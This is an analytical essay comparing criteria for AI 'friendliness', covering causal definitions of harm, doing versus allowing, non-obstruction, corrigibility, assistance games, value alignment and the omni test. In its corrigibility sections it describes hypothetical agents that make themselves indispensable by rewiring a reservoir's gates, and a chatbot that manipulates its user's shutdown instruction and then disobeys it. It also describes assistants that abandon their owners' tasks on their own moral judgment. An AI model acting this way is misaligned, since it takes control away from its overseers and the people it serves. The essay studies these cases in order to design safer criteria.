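A definition could avoid relying on duties by using the agent's absence as the baseline, as Marklund and colleagues do. Bystander's silence in W then harms nobody, unless it replaced a human operator who would have sounded the alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh, revised 2025) describes a similar case from Shelly Kagan, in which a king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so this baseline counts the king as causing the death, although he only allows it.

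Comparing an outcome with what would have happened in the agent's absence can also misclassify harm the agent causes as harm it allows. In Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death, and his colleague Hans would have done the same if Franz had stayed at home. Because the victim would have died anyway, this comparison implies that Franz only allowed the death.

Another possible baseline is the initial state. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) objects to using it for influence on people, because people change without being manipulated, often for the better. In W, everyone in the valley is alive at the start, so this baseline would attribute the deaths to the garden sprinkler too.

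### When a second cause is waiting

Franz's case is an example of *preemption*, in which one cause produces a result before a second cause can. Suppose that in situation P, a saboteur will open the gates at noon unless they are already open, and the agent cannot stop him. The agent opens them a minute earlier, and 2 million people drown. They would have drowned anyway, so on the simple counterfactual account the agent causes no harm beyond the minute of life they lost. The agent also passes the minimal criterion, but only vacuously, because mass harm was unavoidable.

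Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, address such cases with a more sophisticated definition of causation. It uses a causal model, which consists of variables and equations for how they depend on one another. For P, let A be 1 if the agent opens the gates, S be 1 if the saboteur does, and D be 1 if the residents drown:

S = ¬A
D = A ∨ S

The saboteur opens the gates only if the agent doesn't, and the residents drown if either one opens them. The agent opened the gates, so A = 1, S = 0 and D = 1. If we change A to 0, S becomes 1 and D stays at 1. But the definition lets us hold other variables at their actual values while we change A. If we keep S at 0, changing A to 0 makes D equal to 0, so the agent caused the deaths. In the paper's own example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, and the same method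 identifies the heart attack as the cause.

To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility and set a *default utility* d, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms a person if:

- H1: the actual outcome has a utility below d.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative event, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

H2 is the contrastive condition, because it compares two events and two outcomes. The harm is *strict* if a third condition also holds:

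- H3: the outcome that the alternative event would really have produced is no worse than the actual one.

If the residents' default is to be alive, the agent in P strictly harms them.

Richens and colleagues can also handle preemption, by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to its result. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have. Alice counts as harming Bob if we ignore her effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose whichever paths give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that different questions call for different paths. They give two stories that have the same causal model, though intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first. In the first, she steals 1 dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing 2. In the second, she shoots Bob to spare him death by torture.

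The definition of causation is still under revision. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) discusses Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. It proposes, roughly, ignoring the backup process and asking whether the result would then have depended on the event.

### Default utilities and silence

Beckers and colleagues hold that a failure to act can be a cause. In W, Bystander's silence caused the residents to die rather than survive, so H2 holds. Whether the silence harmed them depends on H1, and therefore on the default.

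Beckers and colleagues use the default to separate harming from failing to benefit. In their example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so the default is that he gets none and Batman does no harm. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a new set every season, the default is that he gets the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them.

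We could excuse Bystander in this way only by setting the residents' default no higher than being dead. But H1 concerns only the outcome, so that default would also excuse whoever caused the leak. Richens and colleagues make this objection with another golf story. Alice keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding one. Any default high enough to make the robbery harmful also makes keeping the clubs harmful. The default utility therefore can't separate doing harm from allowing it in W. If the residents' default is being alive, then on this account Bystander harmed 2 million people.

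A second objection concerns cases like W\*, where a hidden device would have cut the siren's cable. In one such case, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy marksman then shoots. If the officer had tried, a different marksman would have shot the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition holds fixed the fact that this other marksman did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues consider this a false positive, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. By the same calculation, Bystander harmed the residents in W\*. This result agrees with Frankfurt's judgement about Jones, so it may be less of a flaw in a test of friendliness.

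### The breach

In B, opening the gates kills 2 million people and shutting them kills all 3 million. A self-driving car in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* has a similar choice. It detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to react. It steers into a fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the stationary car and 1 for no injury. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary one, Bob would have been unhurt had it not steered, so steering harmed him. However, it did not strictly harm him, because he would actually have been worse off if the car had not steered. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right, the harm is strict.

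Suppose we treat the valley as one person whose utility is the fraction of residents who survive, with a default of 1. Opening the gates gives a utility of ⅓ and shutting them gives 0. Opening them is harmful but not strictly harmful, like steering into the fence, while shutting them is strictly harmful. Careful would therefore satisfy a ban on strict mass harm and Hoarder would violate it, a result the minimal criterion could not give.

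The result is more complicated if we assess each resident separately. The 2 million who drown when the gates open would also have drowned in the breach, so opening the gates harms nobody compared with shutting them. Shutting them harms the other million, who would have lived if the gates had been opened. Under the causal definition, the verdict depends on which variables we choose. Suppose one variable represents whether water from the gates reaches a resident, and another represents whether water from the breach does. We can hold either at its actual value, so each option counts as the cause of all the deaths that follow it.

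| How we assess harm in B | Open the gates | Shut the gates |
|---|---|---|
| The valley as one person | harm, but not strict harm | strict harm |
| Each resident, compared with the other option | nobody harmed | 1 million harmed |
| Each resident, with two causal variables | 2 million strictly harmed | 3 million strictly harmed |

On the last approach, the agent does mass harm whatever it does, so the rival requirement needs an exemption for unavoidable harm after all.

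One could replace the two variables with a single one that records how the water arrives. Neither option then causes the 2 million deaths, but the same change in P would excuse the agent that drowned people before the saboteur could. The cases do differ, because P has two independent threats, whereas in B the same water arrives by one of two routes. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) discusses a similar pair of test cases, "early preemption" and "simple switch", and notes that one recent definition fails to distinguish them, although the event in question should count as a cause only in the first.

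### More than two options, and more than one step

A definition that compares every available action can attribute harm where doctors would not. Richens and colleagues point out that the quantitative version of Beckers and colleagues' account attributes harm to treatment 1, because some patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2. In the model above, these are 16 per cent of all patients (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8), although treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment.

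Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud describe a hypothetical trial of tuberculosis treatments. Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the others keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics fully cure one in six and leave the others with a less resistant form. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than without treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better without treatment than on weak antibiotics.

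The definition Sawant and Stensrud criticise counts how many patients are worse off, but not by how much. Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of the loss, and with a fixed default it gives each treatment a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. Sawant and Stensrud also note that circular rankings can't occur when there are only two outcomes. A requirement that considers only whether each person lives or dies therefore avoids them.

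Two recent definitions change what the comparison covers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers cases in which a baseline decision turned out well, and measures how much harm the agent's own model of the world predicts from a different decision. By this measure, for the patients who recover untreated, treatment 2 scores 0.2 and treatment 1 scores zero. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions at each time step and calculates the proportion of individuals who do worse under the action that is better on average. If each step's outcome covers only that step's deaths, this proportion leaves out the harm that Delayer does in Q.

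### Is doing harm worse than allowing it?

These definitions show how one might state the rival requirement, but whether to prefer it to the minimal criterion depends on whether doing harm is morally different from allowing it.

James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people judge the two men equally bad, which Rachels took to support his conclusion. Kagan objects that a factor may matter in some cases without mattering in every case. Warren Quinn answers that the distinction concerns how much it takes to *justify* an act. Killing may need a stronger justification than letting die, even though the two are equally bad when unjustified.

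Defenders of the distinction usually appeal to rights. Philippa Foot argued that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to aid. Warren Quinn connected the greater strength of these rights to people's ownership of their bodies. If others may kill a person whenever they would gain more than that person would lose, the person has no real say over their own body. Frances Kamm described a trolley case with five people on each track. If doing and allowing were morally the same, it wouldn't matter whether a bystander diverted the trolley, but it seems clear that it does matter.

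Other critics accept that people distinguish doing harm from allowing it, but ask what the difference is. Jonathan Bennett proposed that an agent does harm if most of the ways it could have behaved would have avoided the result, and allows harm if most would have led to it. It is hard to see why the number of ways should matter morally, and Bennett concluded that the distinction does not matter in itself. His account also has counterexamples. If any movement would set off a bomb, most ways of behaving lead to the explosion, so on his account someone who sets it off by waving an arm only allows the explosion.

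Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm would lead to paralysis. Almost anything a person does will contribute to some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should be as passive as possible. The requirement at the start of this section is vulnerable to this objection because it counts every possible outcome without a time limit. Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only if the behaviour raises someone's risk in advance. Adding this condition would let the agent run the reservoir normally.

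The distinction combines a strict limit on doing harm with a permission to allow it, and machines may be bound by the limit without having the permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks that reasons based on the victim's moral status arguably apply to machines as they do to people, but that reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not. Woollard defends the permission by arguing that our bodies and belongings are not really ours if we must always use them for others. A reservoir controller has no life of its own to protect, and it loses nothing by sounding the alarm. The case for excusing Bystander is therefore weak, while the case against the agent in P is as strong as it would be against a person. This favours keeping the minimal criterion and adding a ban on doing harm, rather than replacing the criterion with such a ban.

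Combining the minimal criterion with a ban on causing harm can produce conflicts. If the only way to save 2 million people in the valley is to divert the flood onto a town of 600,000, the minimal criterion requires the agent to divert it, because 600,000 deaths are below the threshold. Diverting the flood would violate a ban on killing anyone, but not a ban on doing *mass* harm. Philosophers disagree about the trolley problem, a small-scale version of this case. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the variant in which a bystander decides, first thought that diverting the trolley was permissible, but argued 22 years later that it was not.

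## How stronger criteria compare with the minimal one

An agent could satisfy both the minimal criterion and a ban on doing mass harm and still make people miserable. For example, it might lock every resident of the valley indoors so that nobody can drown. Several richer criteria exclude such an agent, but in general they do not include the minimal criterion, so an agent could meet them and still fail to avoid mass harm when it can.

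### Leaving people able to pursue their goals

Many safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, which means, roughly, that people can correct them or shut them down without resistance or manipulation. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggested that the underlying reason for wanting this is *non-obstruction*. An agent is non-obstructive for a set of goals G if people could achieve each of those goals at least as well with the agent switched on as with it switched off:

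for every goal P in G: V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

V_P is how well people would do, by the standards of P, if they pursued P.

The valley's council might want the reservoir mainly for electricity, drinking water or fishing. Suppose that without the agent, its engineers could achieve 60 per cent of the ideal result for any of these goals. An agent that maximises electricity whatever the council says might achieve 95 per cent for that goal but 10 per cent for the others, so it obstructs two of the three. An agent that follows the council's directions might achieve 90 per cent for whichever goal the council has, so it obstructs none. It doesn't need to know the goal in advance, because the council's directions depend on its goal. The set G can't contain every conceivable goal, because any agent obstructs the goal of never switching it on.

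Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, gave non-obstruction a formal version that compares letting the agent run with shutting it down. Let U be the human's utility and U₀ the utility if the agent shuts down. For each goal in the set, they change the human's utility function, adjust the human's behaviour to match, and require:

E[U] ≥ E[U₀]

An agent is obedient if it always shuts down on request. It keeps the human *vigilant* if the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutting down would be better than continuing. There is a proof that an agent has both properties if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of goal and behaviour that does not itself undermine the human's vigilance.

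This version has a loophole, because an agent can make itself indispensable. At the reservoir, it could rewire the gates to open whenever it shuts down. Letting it run is then better for almost any goal. Carey and Everitt close the loophole by adding a condition, *caution*, which requires that shutdown leave the human no worse off than a neutral level. This agent also fails Turner's comparison, since people who wanted to run the reservoir themselves were better off before they switched the agent on.

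Neither version implies the minimal criterion. If nobody else would sound the alarm in W, people are no worse off when Bystander stays silent than they would be if Bystander were switched off. Bystander therefore obstructs no goal, but it still fails the minimal criterion.

The two criteria agree where people could have protected themselves without the agent. Let P be the goal of avoiding mass harm, worth 1 if no mass harm occurs and 0 otherwise. If people who pursue P are certain to succeed without the agent, V_P(off) is 1. Non-obstruction then requires V_P(on) to be 1, so the probability of mass harm is zero as long as people pursue P.

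In other situations the criteria can conflict, so that no agent can satisfy both. This happens in the case where the only way to save the valley is to divert the flood onto a town of 600,000. The minimal criterion requires the diversion, but non-obstruction forbids it if G includes the townspeople's survival, because they would have lived if nobody had switched the agent on.

Critics of non-obstruction also object that it forbids any change that sets back any goal. Suppose the council is pursuing electricity but might really want fishing, and the agent knows a schedule that yields 99 per cent as much electricity and far more fish. If telling the council about it would reduce electricity output by that 1 per cent, the agent must keep quiet. A tolerance solves this, such as requiring only 98 per cent of what people would achieve without the agent. But if the goal is the survival of 3 million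 residents, a 2 per cent tolerance allows 60,000 deaths.

### Learning what a person wants

An *assistance game* models an agent that helps someone without knowing exactly what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined such games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both players know how probable its possible values were at the start. Turned into a predicate, the robot's task becomes:

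F(π, s) ⇔ π maximises E[ ∑ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ], given what the agent has observed

Here aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions at time t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose a robot is unsure whether its operator wants a sluice open or shut, and gives "open" a probability of 60 per cent. Both receive a reward of 1 if the robot does what the operator wants and 0 otherwise. If the robot has to guess, it opens the sluice, and the expected reward is 0.6. Now let the operator move first. Operators who want the sluice shut nudge the lever, which reduces the reward by 0.1, and the others leave it alone. The robot can then tell what the operator wants, and the expected reward rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Because they share the reward, the operator has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither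 aim is written into the game.

What the robot can infer from one action depends on how the human behaves in general. For example, if the operator pushes a lever all day, the robot learns nothing from a single push. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Researchers have also made the games much larger. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used around ten or fewer possible values of θ and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

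Assistance does not imply the minimal criterion, because θ describes only one person's preferences. If the dam's owner cares only about the company's costs, an agent that serves the owner may stay silent in W. Uncertainty about θ does not prevent this, since the agent becomes more likely to stay silent as it learns what the owner wants.

Even a kind owner may not be enough to prevent a disaster. Suppose the owner counts every death equally and the delay in Q leads to a breach fifty years later. If γ is 0.9 per year, the 2 million deaths count as much as about 10,000 deaths today, so a large enough immediate saving outweighs them. The agent may also ignore what the owner tells it. Carey and Everitt report a proof that, in some toy problems, this kind of agent has an incentive to follow instructions when the human gives optimal ones, but they add that it may ignore instructions if the human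 is less rational or its initial probabilities are wrong. For example, if it gives zero probability to the owner caring about the valley, nothing the owner says will change that belief.

Assistance does not imply non-obstruction either. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction about shutting down, works out what the user really wants, and then disobeys the instruction. It therefore shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same behavior would give an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. They also construct an assistance game in which the optimal agent is similarly obstructive.

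One response is to let the agent serve everyone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs. This gives people a reason to mislead the robot, for example by exaggerating how much they want something. Impossibility theorems about voting also apply to these games. In one version, people first demonstrate their preferences by making choices that affect their own payoffs, so misleading the robot means accepting a worse result from those choices. A separate problem with maximising the sum is that enough small gains can outweigh a million deaths.

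### Widening people's options

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, define benefit by what people are able to do and be. They build on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Their model uses three sets for each person:

- Q contains all the ways of living the person could choose, given their resources, abilities and society.
- Q\* contains the ways of living in Q that keep the person above a minimum level of every basic capability. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment.
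- M contains the best options in Q by the person's own considered values. An option is in M if no other option in Q is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

A prime marks a set after the agent has acted. For people who had some acceptable way of living to begin with, London and Heidari give two conditions that an action must meet to be permissible:

Q\*′ ≠ ∅

∀b ∈ M ∃b′ ∈ Q′: b′ is at least as good as b

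The person must still have some way of living above the minimum, and each of their best plans must still have a match. If at least one of those plans also has a strictly better match, the action advances the person's life plans. An action can also benefit a person by improving their basic capabilities.

Suppose Ana judges her life by her career and her family. Her options score (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and M contains the first two. If an agent raises the first option to (4, 1) and leaves the others unchanged, Ana benefits. If it replaces all three with (5, 2), her total score is higher, but the second condition fails because the new option doesn't match the 3 for family that she could have had before. London and Heidari do not add the scores because they reject the assumption that every part of a life fits on a single scale.

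The order of the quantifiers also matters here. "∃b′ ∀b" would require one new option, such as (3, 3), that matches every old plan. With "∀b ∃b′", each plan can have its own match, which leaves the choice between career and family to Ana.

Either condition can be met without the other. A writer who loses the only quiet room in town may still live above every minimum, but has lost a plan that nothing replaces. If an agent leaves the mountains but removes every safe way of living, a climber whose only ambition is to climb without ropes keeps that plan but has no safe way to live.

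Beneficence does not imply the minimal criterion. In this model, an agent interacts with people by changing their resources, abilities or society, so staying silent is not an interaction. An agent could therefore satisfy beneficence by giving every resident something they value, yet fail the minimal criterion by saying nothing about the leak. Conversely, the model forbids diverting the flood, which the minimal criterion requires, because doing so leaves 600,000 townspeople with no options.

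### Getting the values exactly right

*Total alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an agent that can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, and therefore of any plan. "Value" here means whatever people really do value, should value or want from an AI. Such an agent doesn't need simplified orders such as "keep your impact low". The minimal criterion is also a simplified order, and an agent that merely follows such an order may find a plan that technically complies but is nearly as bad as one the order forbids.

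A definition of friendliness must add that the agent acts on its assessment. With V for true value, it might read:

F(π, s) ⇔ E[V] under π from s ≥ E[V] under π′ from s, for every available policy π′

A correct ranking of outcomes isn't enough to choose between actions when their results are uncertain. People can agree that no deaths are better than 1 million and that 1 million are better than 3 million, but still disagree about whether 1 million certain deaths are better than an even chance of 3 million or none.

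Total alignment does not imply the minimal criterion. Suppose the right values add up everyone's welfare, and flooding a valley would kill 2 million people but give each of 8 billion others a benefit worth a thousandth of a life. The benefits are worth 8 million lives, so a totally aligned agent floods the valley, although it could have kept everyone alive.

Anyone who finds this monstrous can reply that the right values don't add up in this way. That may be correct, but it is a claim about ethics and doesn't follow from the definition, which leaves the content of V open. The implication holds if the right values rank every policy that might lead to mass harm below every policy that can't. Such values would also reject any benefit, however large, that came with the slightest avoidable chance of mass harm.

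Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes finding the values rather than assuming them. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his *volition* is for B even though he decides on A. The proposal applies the same idea to all of humanity. The agent works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The agent acts only where those wishes agree.

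Agreement is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, confused one of 60 per cent. A simple reconstruction gives each person a weight wᵢ(x) from −1 to 1 for how strongly and clearly their extrapolated self favours x, and takes the average:

C(x) = average of wᵢ(x) over all people

If 60 per cent have a weight of 0.1, 10 per cent have −1 and the rest have 0, C(x) is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the 10 per cent prevail. Preventing something also takes less agreement than making something specific happen. This favours preventing mass harm, since almost everyone would presumably oppose it. But before publishing, he decided that these rules might not belong in the initial design, because they could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt.

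An agent built this way can still fail the minimal criterion. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, it should not guess, but leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. This precaution is sensible, but if the agent takes it in W just before it would have sounded the alarm, 2 million people drown.

Coherent extrapolated volition coincides with total alignment only if the extrapolated wishes are the right values. Yudkowsky argues that any moral theory someone might prefer came from a human mind, so the extrapolation already accounts for it. If a moral argument would persuade everyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolated people would accept it too. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that even ideally informed humans could all be wrong.

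### The assistants that never came back

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* treats the right values as hard to find. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) imagines that finding them is easy. In this scenario, philosophers discover the correct moral theory, T, flaming letters in the sky confirm it, and engineers build T into every AI assistant. The Jones family's assistant then goes out to do the weekly shopping and doesn't come back.

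According to T, an agent without moral standing should always help those in greatest need rather than do chores for fairly privileged people. Agents that followed T would build wells, distribute medical supplies and weave mosquito nets.

Baum concludes that morality is only one of several standards for AI, alongside the law, safety and the user's intentions. An agent can satisfy one perfectly and fail another. He suggests that morality may not require people to be saints and may allow them to build a tool that gives some weight to its owner's goals.

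This reply has a weak point. If people are allowed to keep something for themselves, the correct theory should include that permission, and it is odd for the theory to let the Joneses do their own shopping but not send an assistant. People who think that moral requirements override all others can accept this result and tell the Joneses to go to the shop themselves. Baum leaves open whether moral requirements do override all others.

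The case is more convincing as a warning about specifications. The right action for an agent that is free to choose may differ from what people want from an agent they built for a job. Yudkowsky's "value" covers both, so two designers could aim for total alignment and build assistants that behave quite differently. Someone who needs groceries is better served by an agent that fetches them within moral limits than by one that does whatever is morally best.

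Baum also holds that ethical agents will in practice be safe. A totally aligned agent that floods a valley can still be safe, because he defines safety as the absence of harmful malfunctions in the intended uses. By that definition, an AI that terrorists use to attack critical infrastructure is safe if it works as designed. Safety in this sense does not imply the minimal criterion either.

### Which criteria imply which

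If an agent meets one criterion but fails another, the first does not imply the second. Seven agents are enough to test all the pairs. In the table, "assistance" means serving the agent's owner, "total alignment" uses values that add up welfare, silence does not count as doing harm, and non-obstruction has a small tolerance. "Beneficence" means meeting London and Heidari's two conditions for everyone the agent affects and giving some of them a meaningful benefit.

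| What the agent does | Minimal criterion | No mass harm done | Non-obstruction | Assistance | Beneficence | Total alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods the valley for a small benefit to billions, against its owner's wishes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Floods the valley for no wider benefit because its owner wants this | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Gives every resident a gift, then stays silent in W as its owner wishes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
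| Locks everyone indoors, including its owner, when there is no danger | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Drowns the residents a minute before an unstoppable saboteur would, against its owner's wishes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Abandons the family shopping to build wells | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Replaces a football pitch that nobody uses with a clinic that everyone wants | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

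Two rows need further assumptions. The wells count as beneficent only if the Joneses' best plans don't depend on having an assistant. The clinic is obstructive because G may include goals that nobody has yet, such as playing football. Beneficence ignores such goals, since London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed.

Beneficence implies doing no mass harm, but the table shows that the other twenty-nine possible implications among the six criteria fail. Beneficence requires leaving each person a match for each of their best plans, and a dead person has no options left. The implication holds only if both criteria cover the same period. London and Heidari assess people's options at the time of the interaction, and an action could widen those options today and kill the same people in ten years.

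### Knowledge and disputed ethics

Applying the minimal criterion requires knowing which deaths count, but not what makes a life good, so people who disagree about liberty, religion or the value of future generations can still agree that Bystander fails. The drawback is that an agent that locks everyone indoors, an agent that kills 999,999 people and a sponge all pass.

Yudkowsky objects to short lists of moral rules for AI because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an agent that cares about only ten of them will sacrifice the rest. He mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and pain but care nothing for their liberty. This objection is strong against making the minimal criterion an agent's only goal. It is weaker if the criterion is used only to reject agents, because rejecting some agents does not mean endorsing the rest.

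The richer criteria exclude many of these agents, but designers must first settle questions on which people disagree. Carey and Everitt note that their definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and that designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. They hope for approximations that need less knowledge, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits or methods that favour small and reversible effects. Obedience requires no knowledge of values, but it does require a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for an agent that runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other agents.

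London and Heidari do not currently intend their model for automated use, which they expect to face ethical and technical obstacles. In *what is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith is cautious about rich definitions because he suspects they are conceptually unclear and needlessly ambitious. He does not count handing civilisation over to trusted superintelligences among the benefits worth aiming for.

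Among the stronger criteria, non-obstruction seems to offer the best trade-off. It excludes the agent that locks everyone indoors, and designers need only list the goals people might have, without deciding which are right. It cannot replace the minimal criterion, because it does not exclude Bystander. Using both criteria requires a rule for cases such as the diverted flood, and any such rule brings back part of the ethical dispute.

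| Criterion | Requires | Permits | Must know about human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | avoiding mass harm wherever it is avoidable | uselessness, confinement and deaths below the threshold | which deaths count |
| No mass harm done | not killing a million people | standing by while others die | which deaths count, and which duties set the baseline |
| Non-obstruction | leaving people at least as able to achieve each listed goal | standing by, and harm that would have happened anyway | which goals people might have |
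| Assistance | maximising one person's expected reward | whatever that person wants | the possible rewards and how likely each is |
| Beneficence | preserving everyone's basic options and best plans, and improving some | standing by while others die | the minimum level of each capability, and each person's considered values |
| Total alignment | maximising true value | any number of deaths for a large enough gain | everything |
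| Coherent extrapolated volition | acting on wishes that people would share if better informed | shutting down in an emergency | how to extrapolate and combine people's wishes |

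## From single situations to all situations

Careful passes the minimal criterion in Q, B and W. Whether it is friendly without qualification depends on which other situations count. Let S, the *domain*, be the set of situations that count. An agent is universally friendly over S if it is friendly in every member of S:

Friendly(π, S) ⇔ ∀s ∈ S: F(π, s)

The formula is a reconstruction, and F can be any predicate on an agent and a situation. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the minimal criterion with the guarantee reading of "avoidable", under which mass harm is avoidable only if some strategy prevents it whatever others do.

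### What "every" requires

A single counterexample refutes a claim of universal friendliness. Bystander fails in W, so it is not universally friendly over Q, B and W. It can still be friendly in some of them, because the negation of "friendly in every situation" is "unfriendly in at least one". In Q, for example, Bystander repairs the dam just as Careful does.

Adding situations to S can make the requirement harder to meet, but never easier. Careful is universally friendly over Q, B and W, but not if we add L1 and L2, since no deterministic policy passes in both. If S is empty, every agent meets the requirement. A claim that an agent is universally friendly therefore has no definite meaning without a stated domain.

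There is an exception if the definition of F changes along with S. The know-how reading requires one strategy that works in every situation that looks the same, so the possibility of the hidden device in W\* excused Bystander even in W. Counting more situations as possible can therefore excuse an agent as well as condemn it.

The formula also doesn't account for how likely a situation is, so an agent that fails once in ten thousand years gets the same result as one that fails every year. It doesn't rank the agents that fail, either. We could call one agent at least as friendly as another if it fails only in situations where the other fails too. By this standard, Careful is friendlier than both Delayer and Bystander over Q, B and W. Delayer fails only in Q and Bystander only in W, so neither is at least as friendly as the other.

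Under the minimal criterion, an agent can fail only in situations where it has both a safe way to act and a disastrous one. We can therefore drop all other situations, which make up much of S, without changing any verdict.

### Four domains

| Domain | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | everything one can describe without contradiction | the sound of the siren turns the dam into water |
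| Physically possible | everything the laws of nature allow | the agent runs a dam on Mars |
| Reachable by this agent | everything that could arise from its starting point, given its abilities and what others might do | a leak that nobody foresaw |
| Expected in use | everything its designers plan for | the spring flood |

Each domain contains the one below it, provided that the designers plan only for things that could happen.

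The logically possible domain is too large to be useful. For any deterministic policy and any set of gauge readings, there is a logically possible situation with those readings in which the policy's action drowns the valley and every other action is safe. The policy fails there because mass harm is avoidable, so no deterministic policy is universally friendly over this domain. Choosing at random doesn't help much. If the agent has n options, there is a situation in which the only safe option is the one it is least likely to choose, and it chooses that option with a probability of at most 1/n.

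On the know-how reading, by contrast, every policy passes because mass harm is never avoidable. For any strategy and any situation, there is now another situation that looks the same to the agent and in which that strategy fails. On either reading, we can no longer use this domain to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

Restricting S to physically possible situations removes some traps but not all. It excludes a siren that turns concrete into water, but not a siren that a saboteur has wired to explosives. Such traps may even be reachable, if a saboteur can get into the building.

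"Reachable" can mean reachable by any agent with the same abilities or only by an agent that follows π. Careful repairs the dam in Q, so it never faces B, the breach that delay would cause. Under the narrower meaning, B is in Delayer's domain but not in Careful's, so we would be judging the two agents over different situations. The reachable domain also changes when someone gives the agent new equipment or installs the same program at another dam.

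The situations expected in use are the easiest to list, but a definition that covers only those depends on what the designers thought of. If they never think of a leak, W is not in S, and Bystander counts as universally friendly.

### The omni test

Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), goes beyond even what is physically possible. He imagines that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome simply by choosing it. The AI passes this "omni test" if we should expect it to remain aligned, cause no catastrophe or fail safely. If s⁺ is situation s with these powers added, the test might read:

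∀s ∈ S: in s⁺, π remains aligned, causes no catastrophe or fails safely

Yudkowsky argues that if an agent would do harm with unlimited power, only its lack of knowledge or ability prevents the harm, and people can't be very confident about what an advanced agent is unable to do. He does not expect anyone to build an omnipotent machine, but he thinks it is a mistake to write a program that would hurt its makers if it could. He compares such a program to rocket software that would blow up the engines if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the fault even if no such alignment were due for a century, because they would conclude that the software handled some general case wrongly.

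If a system is safe only because its programmers will notice any sudden gain in capability and press a pause button, its safety depends on no gain being too fast for them to react. A design that passes the omni test would detect the gain itself and pause until a programmer approved. Lists of forbidden plans have a similar weakness, because an agent that gains new powers may be able to carry out plans that nobody thought to forbid. A narrow list of permitted plans stays narrow however powerful the agent becomes. Yudkowsky would still add physical barriers, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

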